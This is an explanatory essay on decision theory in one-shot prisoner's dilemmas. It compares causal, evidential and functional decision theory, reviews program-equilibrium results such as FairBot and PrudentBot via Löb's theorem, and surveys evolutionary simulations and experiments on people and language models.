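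The program can try out different choices, and the match holds for all of them. Two synchronised clocks also strike together, though neither controls the other, but a clock can't try out different times to see whether the other one follows. The link between the gene and cooperation would fail a test like this. Suppose half of all people have the gene, and Rose could play a thousand trial games, each time as a new person with newly drawn genes. If she decided to cooperate in all of them, she would have the gene in about five hundred, not nine hundred.

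The test is less helpful for working out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose two identical programs have both defected. Given their code and inputs, defection was the only possible result. If one had cooperated, we could argue that the other would have cooperated too, because they are identical. We could also argue that the other would still have defected, because this program always defects on these inputs. Defenders of cooperation dismiss the two mismatched outcomes as impossible, but one of the matching outcomes, mutual cooperation, was impossible as well. The program has to evaluate both matching outcomes when choosing, since it hasn't yet computed which one is possible.

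The whiteboard test is also stricter than Rose needs. If one twin wore a red hat and the other a blue one, they might soon draw different things but still press the same button when real money was at stake. The match in the real choice is what should matter to her.

### Seeing the opponent's move first

If Rose saw her twin's move before choosing, she would have an input that her twin lacked, so their moves would no longer be guaranteed to match. But an opponent can take this into account by predicting what she would do if she saw it cooperate. It cooperates if it predicts that she would cooperate, and defects otherwise. She then sees its move and makes her own.

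If she sees the predictor cooperate, then under CDT she should defect, because defecting gets her 3 instead of 2. She should also defect under EDT, since her act can't be evidence about a move she has already seen. The predictor foresees this and usually defects, in which case she defects too and gets 1.

A follower of UDT compares plans instead. Let p be the predictor's accuracy. If her plan is to return cooperation and answer defection with defection, she gets 2 when the prediction is right and 1 when it is wrong. If her plan is always to defect, she gets 1 when the prediction is right and 3 when it is wrong. So

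value of returning cooperation = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

value of always defecting = p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Returning cooperation is better than defecting when p is above 2/3. At an accuracy of 0.9, returning cooperation is worth 1.9 and defecting is worth 1.2. In the ordinary game, cooperating with the same predictor was worth 1.8, and the threshold was 3/4. Rose does better here because she can see when the predictor has wrongly defected and avoid the payoff of 0.

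FDT gives the same answer because of how it handles observations. A follower of CDT or EDT who sees cooperation rules out every situation in which the opponent defected. Under FDT, Rose instead changes which variable she sets, from her output in the ordinary game to her output on seeing cooperation. When she imagines defecting, she also imagines that she would probably have seen the opponent defect.

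Choosing whole policies, as in UDT, matters most when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy of Rose sees the number 1 and another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if they make different moves. If each works out the best response to her own number, the same reasoning may lead both to the same move. They win if both adopt the policy "cooperate on 1, defect on 2".

Under either theory, Rose cooperates after seeing the opponent cooperate only if the opponent predicted how she would respond to seeing it. Suppose the opponent had instead modelled her in the ordinary game, where she doesn't see its move, and someone then leaked the move to her. Her response to the leak played no part in the prediction, so she should defect and take the 3.

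### Whether it is an error to turn down the 3

Hilda follows UDT. She sees that a predictor of her response has cooperated, and she cooperates, although she is certain that defecting would get her 3 and cooperating will get her 2. Her choice violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill defends. Under this principle, a person who is certain what each act will bring should choose the one that brings more.

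Hilda can't defend herself as an evidential theorist would, by saying that her act is evidence about her opponent. Someone can therefore consistently cooperate with a predictor whose move they can't see and defect in Hilda's place. Her defence has to be that her policy is a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for this. One is that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves beforehand to return cooperation, and if it is rational to bind oneself, it is rational to act as if one had. Another is that a follower of EDT would pay not to see the opponent's move, while Hilda never has to pay to avoid information. If a blindfold restored the ordinary game, it would raise the follower's average from 1.2 to 1.8, so the follower should pay up to 0.6 for it.

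They also compare the case with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Once there, he gains nothing by paying. Many people think he should pay, yet the same people would take both boxes if they could see a million dollars in one. The two problems have the same structure. But if the hitchhiker didn't pay, he would also be cheating someone who had saved his life, and that may be why many people think he should pay.

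The argument from binding is weaker than it looks. A causal theorist already accepts that Maud should have taken a pill before her scan, but denies that this makes it rational for her to cooperate afterwards. Hilda's case makes that denial easier to accept, because Hilda can see her opponent's move.

If Hilda makes an error, it is hard to find in her beliefs. To attribute an unusual dependence belief to her, one would have to say she thinks that her opponent, whose cooperation she can see, would not have cooperated if she had been going to defect. But a causal theorist could agree with that, given a reliable predictor, and still defect. They disagree about whether she should choose the best act now or follow the plan that looked best before she saw anything.

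UDT then has to specify which earlier beliefs to judge the plan by. Hilda could use what she believed that morning, but the same reasoning could take her back to childhood, when she was mistaken about a great deal. There may never have been a time when she knew she would play this game but knew nothing she ought to set aside. The choice matters because a plan that does well against the opponents she once thought likely may do badly against the one she faces. The choice is easy for a single predictor with a known accuracy, but nobody has worked out how to make it for a whole life.

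### Supposing something impossible

If Rose's procedure outputs "cooperate" in her situation, it does so by logical necessity. To evaluate defecting, she has to ask what would follow if it had output "defect", which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They also have no method for discovering what depends on a procedure, whereas Pearl showed how to discover causes from observation and experiment.

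They considered having Rose ask what would happen if she used a different procedure. That is possible, but it doesn't help, because the predictor modelled the procedure she actually uses. She would also have to suppose that this procedure had led it to a different prediction, which is the original problem again.

The post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* uses the sum to show how much such a supposition leaves open. Addition might work normally except for these two numbers, the plus sign might mean something else, or the numeral 1048 might name a different number, and the consequences differ in each case. Similarly, if Rose's procedure had output "defect", it might have made one exception for this game or worked differently everywhere, and she would expect different things of her opponents in each case.

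Schwarz adds that mathematicians normally suppose falsehoods in order to derive contradictions, and that anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if Rose's procedure had output "defect", the predictor would have both defected and cooperated. Her probabilities would also stop obeying the usual laws, because she would still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the procedure outputs "cooperate", while supposing that it doesn't. Schwarz also asks whether she should hold fixed what the procedure outputs in other problems. If she doesn't, FDT could recommend an act in this game because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

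Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even though that may be a contradiction, and people can often tell when others are predicting them and think about how the prediction depends on what they do. The comparison fits Rose while she is still working out her answer, but less well once she is nearly certain that she will cooperate and still has to imagine defecting. She may not need a general theory in the simplest cases, since two copies of a program will obviously give the same output, but she does need one for opponents who resemble her only partly.

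*Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests using this problem to find the act FDT recommends. If a false supposition about FDT lets one prove anything, including 0 = 1, one could discard every supposition that leads to such a proof and keep the act that remains. The post presents this as speculation and notes that nobody has yet written FDT as a formal system in which to look for the proofs. Even if the method worked, it would only reveal which act FDT outputs. FDT is supposed to choose that act by comparing payoffs, and the discarded suppositions would have no payoffs to compare.

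Schwarz suggests a simpler repair, in which Rose could suppose that she is the kind of agent who defects in this game. This supposition is possible because such agents exist, and a good predictor would have recognised her as one. The repair seems to preserve cooperation with predictors and with copies made from Rose, since the copies inherited her character. It is less clear that the repair covers a stranger who arrived at the same procedure independently, because Rose could have been a different kind of agent without the stranger being different.

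### Who runs what

FDT also requires a way to tell whether two physical systems run the same procedure. MacAskill describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that prints a minus sign wherever the first prints none, and omits it wherever the first prints one. The two compute the same function if people in the foreign country read a minus sign as we read its absence, but otherwise they might compute different functions. Nothing inside the machines determines which function each one computes.

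Defenders of FDT can reply that the question doesn't need settling. Anyone who knows how the foreign calculator writes its answers can work out what it will print from what the ordinary one shows. If a programmer translates Rose's program into another language, Rose can prove that the translation always behaves as the original does, and can therefore expect it to cooperate if she does. This reply works well for exact translations but doesn't help much with two people whose reasoning is merely alike.

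*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* represents partial similarity between agents as a probability. If two agents' decisions match 80 percent of the time, an agent who sets her output to "cooperate" expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.8. EDT uses the same figure, but a follower of FDT should first exclude whatever part of the match comes from shared moods or genes.

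Suppose Ada and Clara both follow FDT and each plays a stranger. Either the stranger runs the same procedure as the player and will match her move, or the stranger's move doesn't depend on hers. As with an opponent who may or may not be a perfect predictor, each player should cooperate if her credence that the stranger runs her procedure is above 1/2. Ada's credence is 0.6, so she cooperates, while Clara's is 0.4, so she defects. If the stranger does run their procedure, Clara gets 1 when she could have had 2, and her error is one of belief. If the stranger doesn't, Ada is the one who has made an error of belief.

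The same thing can happen with a predictor. Someone who follows FDT may think an opponent looks up her profession in a table, when it actually has a detailed model of her. She defects and gets 1, as Maud did, but her rule is not at fault by FDT's standards.

A player can also be unsure which run of the procedure is her own. If the predictor works by simulating Rose, she might be the simulation, and this could lead even a follower of CDT to cooperate. If she is the simulation, her cooperating causes the opponent to cooperate with the real Rose, who gains 2. If she is the real Rose, cooperating costs her 1. Provided that she cares about the real Rose's payoff as her own, she should cooperate if her credence that she is the simulation is above 1/3. This reasoning fails against a selfish twin, because neither twin's move causes the other's.

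Some of these mistakes are easy to discover. Clara could learn a good deal from the stranger's source code or answers to other problems. But two players could agree on every physical fact about an opponent, and on how often its moves match theirs, and still disagree about whether it runs their procedure. Then, as with Maud, it is unclear whether they differ in their beliefs or in their rules.

### Blackmail and what counts as doing better

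Schwarz's more basic complaint is that FDT gives terrible advice. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under FDT she should refuse if the blackmailer approaches only people he predicts will pay, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

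Yudkowsky and Soares accept the consequence in a similar case, where a blackmailer demands $1,000 and exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 9 in 10,000 people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then loses $900 on average, while a policy of paying loses $1,000. A follower of FDT therefore refuses even after receiving the threat, although she knows that the blackmailer misjudged her and that she will lose $1,000,000. If he misjudged more than 1 in 1,000 such people, she would pay.

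One of Schwarz's readers defended this by saying that a person who refuses is probably only a hypothetical person inside the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

Whether FDT does better than CDT also depends, Schwarz argues, on how one measures it. Hilda's game, with a predictor that is right nine times in ten, shows what he means:

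| | Sees cooperation | Payoff after seeing cooperation | Payoff after seeing defection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT or EDT | 10% of the time | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Follows FDT or UDT | 90% of the time | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |

Whatever a player sees, she does at least as well by following CDT as by following FDT. Followers of FDT do better on average because they usually see cooperation. Schwarz thinks the first comparison is the better test of a decision theory, though he says he can't prove it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare averages in what they call fair problems, where the result depends on what agents do or would do, not on why. A causal theorist can reply that the result in Hilda's game also depends on the opponent's move, which she can't affect.

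In another of Schwarz's cases, even the average doesn't clearly favour FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore seems to tell him to have children. Unlike Hilda's opponent, who predicted her, his father merely ran the same procedure earlier. A commenter objected that the story needs an endless line of fathers who all reason this way, but it doesn't, because Schwarz had said only that the father probably did.

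Schwarz also points out that an agent who values her twin's payoff as much as her own should cooperate even under CDT, although with those values she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. He offers this as a reason to doubt that evolution would have favoured anything like FDT.

### A population of FDT and CDT agents

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tests this with a simulation. The population has 10,000 agents, divided equally between unconditional cooperators, followers of FDT, and unconditional defectors, who represent followers of CDT. In each generation, the program pairs them at random 100 times for single games. It then copies 1 percent of the agents and removes 1 percent, with higher payoffs making an agent more likely to be copied and less likely to be removed. Another 0.1 percent change to a random type.

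Before each game, each player receives a signal of the other's type, which is correct with probability p = 0.9. FDT agents know how common each type is, and they assume that another FDT agent who receives the same signal will make the same move. Let π be an FDT agent's credence, after receiving the signal "FDT", that her opponent is an FDT agent. Her opponent's move depends on her output only if the opponent is an FDT agent and received the correct signal about her, which has probability πp. With these payoffs, she should cooperate if πp is above 1/2. At the start, π is also 0.9, so πp is 0.81, and she cooperates after this signal and defects after the other two.

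The simulation's payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1 are equivalent to the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0. On the usual scale, FDT agents average 1.93 in the first generation, defectors 1.70 and unconditional cooperators 0.70. The FDT agents' losses come from mistakes about which decision procedure other agents use. They cooperate with 5 percent of the defectors they meet and get 0, and they sometimes defect against one another.

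Over the generations, FDT agents take over once signals are right about 65 percent of the time. At 60 percent or less, they never cooperate and spread no faster than defectors. The condition on πp explains the difference, because once the unconditional cooperators have died out and half the population follows FDT, πp is about 0.51 at 65 percent accuracy but only 0.45 at 60 percent. FDT agents also did well in six runs with random payoffs, and when defectors started with a large majority. In that last case they needed the random changes of type, without which defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

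A second simulation used the game in which players see the prediction before they choose, with a predictor that was right 99 percent of the time. FDT agents took over even when the whole population began with CDT. With payoffs and accuracies set at random, FDT agents quickly took over in three of six runs. If the predictor is not accurate enough for the given payoffs, FDT and CDT recommend the same act, so neither type of agent has an advantage.

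The defectors know as much about their opponents as the FDT agents do, so their lower payoffs come from their decision rule. The FDT agents have an odd weakness too, because they base their moves on the signal itself. Even when they know that everyone in the population follows FDT, they defect whenever a signal wrongly indicates otherwise. The paper notes that a better model would let agents with the same beliefs make the same move.

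The simulation doesn't include Schwarz's alternative, a follower of CDT who cares about others. One who cared equally about everyone would always cooperate, and would do as badly as the unconditional cooperators. But one who cared only about her own type could cooperate in response to the same signal as an FDT agent and earn the same payoffs. Selection of this kind favors agents who cooperate with those who will cooperate in return, whether they do so because they follow FDT or because they care about each other.

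## Programs that read each other's code

The arguments about Rose and Maud depend on how accurately an opponent predicts them and on what determines its prediction. Both can be specified exactly if the players are computer programs that receive each other's source code before they move. Suppose Rose and Bill each write a program. Each program runs once on the other's code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and Rose and Bill collect the payoffs. A program can then predict the other's output by proving mathematically what it will be.

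In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither programmer could get more by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, just as mutual defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary game. But Tennenholtz also described a program, which later authors call CliqueBot, that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If Rose and Bill both submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's CliqueBot defects and she gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore also a program equilibrium, and they cooperate in a game played only once.

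CliqueBot is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that it defects against a version of itself with one extra comment in the code. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each proposed the same idea in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee his as a formula in the language of recursion theory, so the two versions would have defected against each other.

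### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever their input. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It is therefore a predicting cooperator that makes its predictions by proof. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot.

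The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can both be encoded as numbers, so these axioms can also be used to reason about what a program will do. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, neither FairBot nor PrudentBot ever cooperates with a program that defects against it.

In each cell below, the first letter is the move of the program on the left, the second is its opponent's move, and the number is the left program's payoff.

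| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C: 2 | C, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, D: 0 |
| DefectBot | D, C: 3 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 |
| FairBot | C, C: 2 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |
| PrudentBot | D, C: 3 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |

These results are for idealised programs that can search through proofs of any length. Two FairBots, two PrudentBots, or one of each form a program equilibrium, because no replacement could get more than 2 from an opponent that never cooperates with a defector. FairBot and CooperateBot also cooperate with each other, but they aren't an equilibrium, since FairBot's programmer could get 3 by submitting DefectBot instead.

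### Why two FairBots cooperate

It isn't obvious that two FairBots will cooperate. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it seems that both will search for a proof, fail to find one, and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them either expected the searches to fail or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs would cooperate because it would be better for them.

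The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove, for some statement, the conditional "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. A system can therefore prove the conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, even though we normally assume that whatever has a proof is true. If the statement is "0 = 1", for example, the conditional amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, which no consistent system of this kind can prove about itself.

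FairBot's code supplies a conditional of exactly this form. Suppose Rose and Bill have written their FairBots in different programming languages.

1. If there is a proof that Rose's program cooperates, Bill's program finds it and cooperates.
2. If there is a proof that Bill's program cooperates, Rose's program finds it and cooperates.
3. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
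4. Step 3 follows from the two programs' code, so the system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
6. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Step 5 relies on Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. We can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S". Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L has one, and from these two results it can prove S. By step 3, S is then true. So if L has a proof, S is true. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, S is true. The system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves S, and neither program has to wait for the other to finish.

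The argument leads to cooperation only because FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects by default. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also considers CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping cooperation and defection in the steps above shows that two CupodBots both defect. Neither program's code mentions payoffs, so neither result depends on mutual cooperation being better for the programmers.

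Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, which is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Swapping the two words in a proof about one program gives a proof of the same length about the other, so their searches either both succeed or both fail, and the programs make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate, which gives FairBot's programmer 3. CupodBot loses as a fallible predictor does, by cooperating with a program that defects.

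### Programs that can't search forever

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch limited FairBot to checking proofs of up to k characters. If k is very small, two such programs find no proof and defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that the two programs cooperate whenever k is large enough.

The limit turns out not to matter much, because the proof of cooperation only has to mention k, not reproduce the search. Its length therefore grows roughly with the number of digits in k, and it fits easily within k characters once k is large enough.

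Two programs can cooperate without being FairBots or having the same limit. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will, where the proof can be longer if the opponent's code is longer. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if both their limits are large enough. Duclaux and colleagues later proved that FairBot with a limit cooperates with itself under a fully specified set of axioms, and checked the proof in the language Lean. Their whole formalisation is about 159,000 lines long, and language models wrote most of it.

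### The payoff that no program can get

Critch thinks these results pose a problem for CDT. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and will print their moves at the same moment. The first settles on cooperating after it has proved that the second will cooperate, but before the second has printed anything, so what the second prints has no effect on the first. On causal grounds, it seems that the second should print "defect" and get 3 instead of 2.

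Critch replies that no program could do this. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against any program that will print "defect". Programs that play FairBot get 2, 1 or 0, never 3, so none of them can gain the extra 1 that defecting seems to offer.

A causal theorist can accept all of this when Rose is choosing which program to submit. FairBot will read her program, so her choice causes its move, and under CDT she should submit something that provably cooperates. She is like Maud on Monday, with the scan still to come. Another theorem of Duclaux and colleagues supports this reading. Suppose that each programmer can always substitute a program that moves differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then program equilibria in which nobody randomises have the same outcomes as equilibria of the ordinary game, which in a prisoner's dilemma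 means mutual defection. FairBot can sustain cooperation only because it can detect the change when someone rewrites a program to defect. (The theorem varies one program at a time, so it doesn't settle what two programmers should do if they reason alike.)

Suppose a cosmic ray hits the second computer after the first has finished its search, and makes it print D instead of C. Rose, who wrote the second program, then gets 3. Critch's result doesn't exclude this, because it concerns what programs output, not printing faults. The causal theorist can therefore say that, with the opponent's move fixed, Rose would have got more if her computer had printed D. No program ever gets the 3, but this is then like Maud's certainty that two of her four outcomes will never occur, which she accepts without changing her mind.

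But this doesn't help Rose write her program. If she follows CDT and adds a last step that switches to "defect" once the opponent's move is fixed, FairBot reads that step along with the rest of the code, finds no proof that her program will cooperate, and defects, as it would against DefectBot.

Whether trying to get the 3 is an error of belief or of rule depends on what the player expects. If Rose submits the program with the extra step and expects 3, she is wrong about a mathematical fact that she could have worked out from FairBot's code. Correcting that belief would be enough to make her submit a program that cooperates, even under CDT. But a program that can reason about its own move might know that FairBot has foreseen its defection, and defect anyway because FairBot's move is already fixed. That program correctly expects a payoff of 1, so it has no false belief about either program's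 code. If it has made a mistake, the mistake is in its rule, as with Maud.

Critch's theorem shows that the first player is mistaken. Critch also says that a program in this position "cannot treat its decision as independent". This criticism of a decision rule goes further than the theorem, and a causal theorist can accept the whole theorem but still reject the criticism.

### What to do about CooperateBot

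FairBot and PrudentBot get the same payoffs against every opponent in the table except CooperateBot, against which FairBot gets 2 and PrudentBot gets 3. FairBot correctly proves from CooperateBot's code that it will cooperate, so the lower payoff doesn't come from a misjudgment. It comes from FairBot's rule, which doesn't check whether CooperateBot would also cooperate with a defector. Gauthier's constrained maximiser lacked the same check, and Danielson added it. Anyone who agrees with Binmore that rational players exploit bad play will prefer PrudentBot.

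Adding the check is surprisingly hard. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program's move depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent treats it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once such a program can prove that FairBot will cooperate with it, it cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot. PrudentBot avoids this problem by testing how its opponent behaves towards a third program, DefectBot.

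To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's search will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic easily proves that DefectBot defects, but it can't rule out that it also proves the opposite, because it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search with the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom.

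A PrudentBot with a length limit can't avoid the difficulty this way. Duclaux and colleagues examined one that uses the same limit, k, for both searches. To cooperate with FairBot or another PrudentBot, it needs a proof that a search of length k fails, and that proof may be longer than k. Whether the proof fits within the limit depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs. If it fits, these programs cooperate as in the table; otherwise they defect against each other. FairBot's cooperation with itself doesn't depend on this problem, because it doesn't require a proof that a search fails.

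Behaviour towards DefectBot is also only a rough guide to what an opponent would do if PrudentBot defected. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any program that it can prove cooperates with FairBot. PrudentBot passes that test, and JustBot passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so they cooperate and get 2 each. But JustBot doesn't check how a program treats JustBot itself, so a program that cooperated with FairBot and defected against JustBot would get 3. PrudentBot misses this higher payoff even though both theorems it proves about JustBot are true.

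No program could avoid every such loss, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker standard by which PrudentBot might count as the best of its kind, but didn't find one.

### Conditionals that are true for the wrong reason

A program could reason more directly about its own two options. Suppose Rose writes a program that cooperates if it can prove both "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and "if I defect, my opponent defects". This looks like Danielson's condition. The program should defect against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot never defects and so the second conditional seems false.

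In fact the program cooperates with CooperateBot. In the logic that these programs use, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. A proof that Rose's program cooperates is therefore also a proof of "if I defect, my opponent defects", whoever the opponent is. The first conditional is easy to prove, because CooperateBot always cooperates. So if there is a proof that Rose's program cooperates, the program can prove both conditionals and does cooperate. This is again a conditional of the form that Löb's theorem requires, so such a proof exists. The program cooperates and gets 2, as FairBot does, so the second condition doesn't change the result against CooperateBot.

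Duclaux and colleagues found the same problem in a published example. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and had stated that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. But a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove this conditional, since it would show that "I cooperate" is false, and DIMCID would then defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists if the length limit is large enough, so DIMCID defects against every opponent. This happens to get it 3 against CooperateBot, but it gets only 1 against FairBot, where a program that provably cooperated would have got 2.

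Neither program has proved anything false, so it is hard to blame their beliefs. They go wrong because their rules treat a conditional as information about what an act would bring about, even when the conditional is true only because the program won't perform the act. Someone who, like Bonanno, treats dependence as a matter of belief could still say that DIMCID has a bad belief about dependence. But that belief would be odd, since DIMCID has a valid proof of the sentence that expresses it.

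Functional decision theorists face a version of this problem when they ask what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it doesn't give. PrudentBot avoids the problem by checking whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, because nothing PrudentBot proves about its own move can make that true by default.

### Seeing only part of the code

FairBot needs its opponent's complete code, which few real players would reveal. Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information about its opponent a program needs. They gave each of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CupodBot, only a set of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. Their transparency scale ran from 0, where a program had no information about its opponent, to 1, where it had its opponent's exact identity. A program cooperated if the opponents it would normally cooperate with had a high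 enough total probability. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1.

When programs required a probability of 0.8, and the probabilities reflected how similarly the eight programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it as programs with higher payoffs became more common. When programs required certainty, cooperation was possible only with complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs, but an opponent that can read Rose only partially may still be able to sustain cooperation.

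Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, found a similar threshold for players that, like neural networks, consist of adjustable numbers. Each player adjusts its numbers step by step to raise its own payoff, and the numbers also influence what the other player does. Selfish adjustment leads towards cooperation once this influence is strong enough compared with the numbers' influence on the player's own move. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this requires a small increase in a player's chance of cooperating to raise the opponent's by more than half as much, the same one half by which a had to exceed b.

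Language models can also write and read programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed comments and class names that hinted at the strategy, and in the hardest version they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time without the class names and 84 percent in the hardest version.

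The models could evidently follow the code and weren't just recognising famous strategies by name. But the test covers only how a strategy treats cooperators. As with the strangers Nora and Joan faced, that doesn't show how it would treat a defector, which a player also needs to know.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all running the model Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match an agent could study the code its opponent had used in the previous one and rewrite its own. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. They also became simpler, and many became variants of tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. In a ten-round match, a program can respond to a defection after it happens, so predicting one matters much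 less.

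## What experiments on people and language models show about defectors

The decision rule of a program like FairBot is in its code. With a person or a language model, an experimenter usually sees only the move and any comments the player makes about it. The move alone reveals very little, since Iris and Maud both defected even though Iris expected 3 and Maud expected 1.

To tell such players apart, an experimenter needs to know what each expects her opponent to do, how she thinks its move would differ if hers did, and how much she cares about anything besides her own payoff. Asking for a prediction covers only part of this. Suppose a player who has decided to defect says her opponent has a 10 percent chance of cooperating. That is roughly b, her credence that it cooperates if she defects, but she hasn't given a, her credence that it cooperates if she cooperates. If a is also 0.1, defecting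 is right under all four theories, but if a is 0.9 because she thinks the opponent is a good predictor, defecting is wrong under EDT and FDT.

Even a question about *a* is ambiguous. The experimenter could ask how often the opponent cooperates with people who cooperate, or whether the opponent would have cooperated with this player if she had cooperated. Maud would answer "always" to the first and "no" to the second. A player who answered "rarely" to the first would disagree with Maud about the opponent itself.

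Preferences are easier to isolate. A player who learns her opponent's move before she chooses should defect under both CDT and EDT unless she cares about something besides her own payoff. (A follower of UDT might still cooperate, as Hilda did.)

### Choosing with and without knowing the other's move

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran this test for *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Their participants played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes after learning the other player's move and sometimes without knowing it. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025), in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*, report how many cooperated, along with the results of a 2006 replication by Busemeyer and Matthews:

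| What the player knew | Cooperated in 1992 | Cooperated in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% | 9% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% | 34% |

The 16 percent who cooperated with a known cooperator gave up money to do so, presumably out of fairness or guilt. But such preferences can't explain all of the 37 percent who cooperated without knowing the other player's move. A player who cares only about outcomes and thinks the two moves are independent has a reason to do that only if she would prefer to cooperate with a known cooperator, a known defector, or both. At most 19 percent (16 plus 3) showed such a preference when they knew the move, so at least 18 percent cooperated for some other reason. A quarter of the participants defected whenever they knew the other player's move but cooperated when they didn't.

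Shafir and Tversky considered this a violation of the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage made part of the standard theory of rational choice. Under this principle, someone who would choose the same act whichever way an uncertain event turned out should also choose it before knowing the outcome. Shafir and Tversky thought that people see the advantage of defecting when they know the other player's move, but lose sight of it when there are two possible moves to consider, because they don't work through each one. On this explanation, the cooperators made a mistake in reasoning and would have defected if they had thought the problem through.

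However, a player who follows EDT and thinks her opponent is likely to match her would behave the same way. While she doesn't know the opponent's move, her a exceeds her b by more than one half, so she cooperates. Once she knows it, a and b are both 1 or both 0, so she defects. She thinks her act is relevant to which case she is in, so she would reject both the sure-thing principle in this case and the causal argument for defecting. So the experiment shows that many people don't choose as if the moves were independent, but it doesn't show whether they follow a different rule or misapply the causal one.

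Shafir and Tversky also suggested that people engage in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if they could influence the other player although they know they can't. They tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which a computer program predicted choices from a database of earlier players' choices, so that nothing suggested backward causation. Of 40 participants, 26 took only one box. Calling this "quasi-magical" presupposes causal decision theory, since an evidential theorist would also take one box, without having to act as if she could influence anything.

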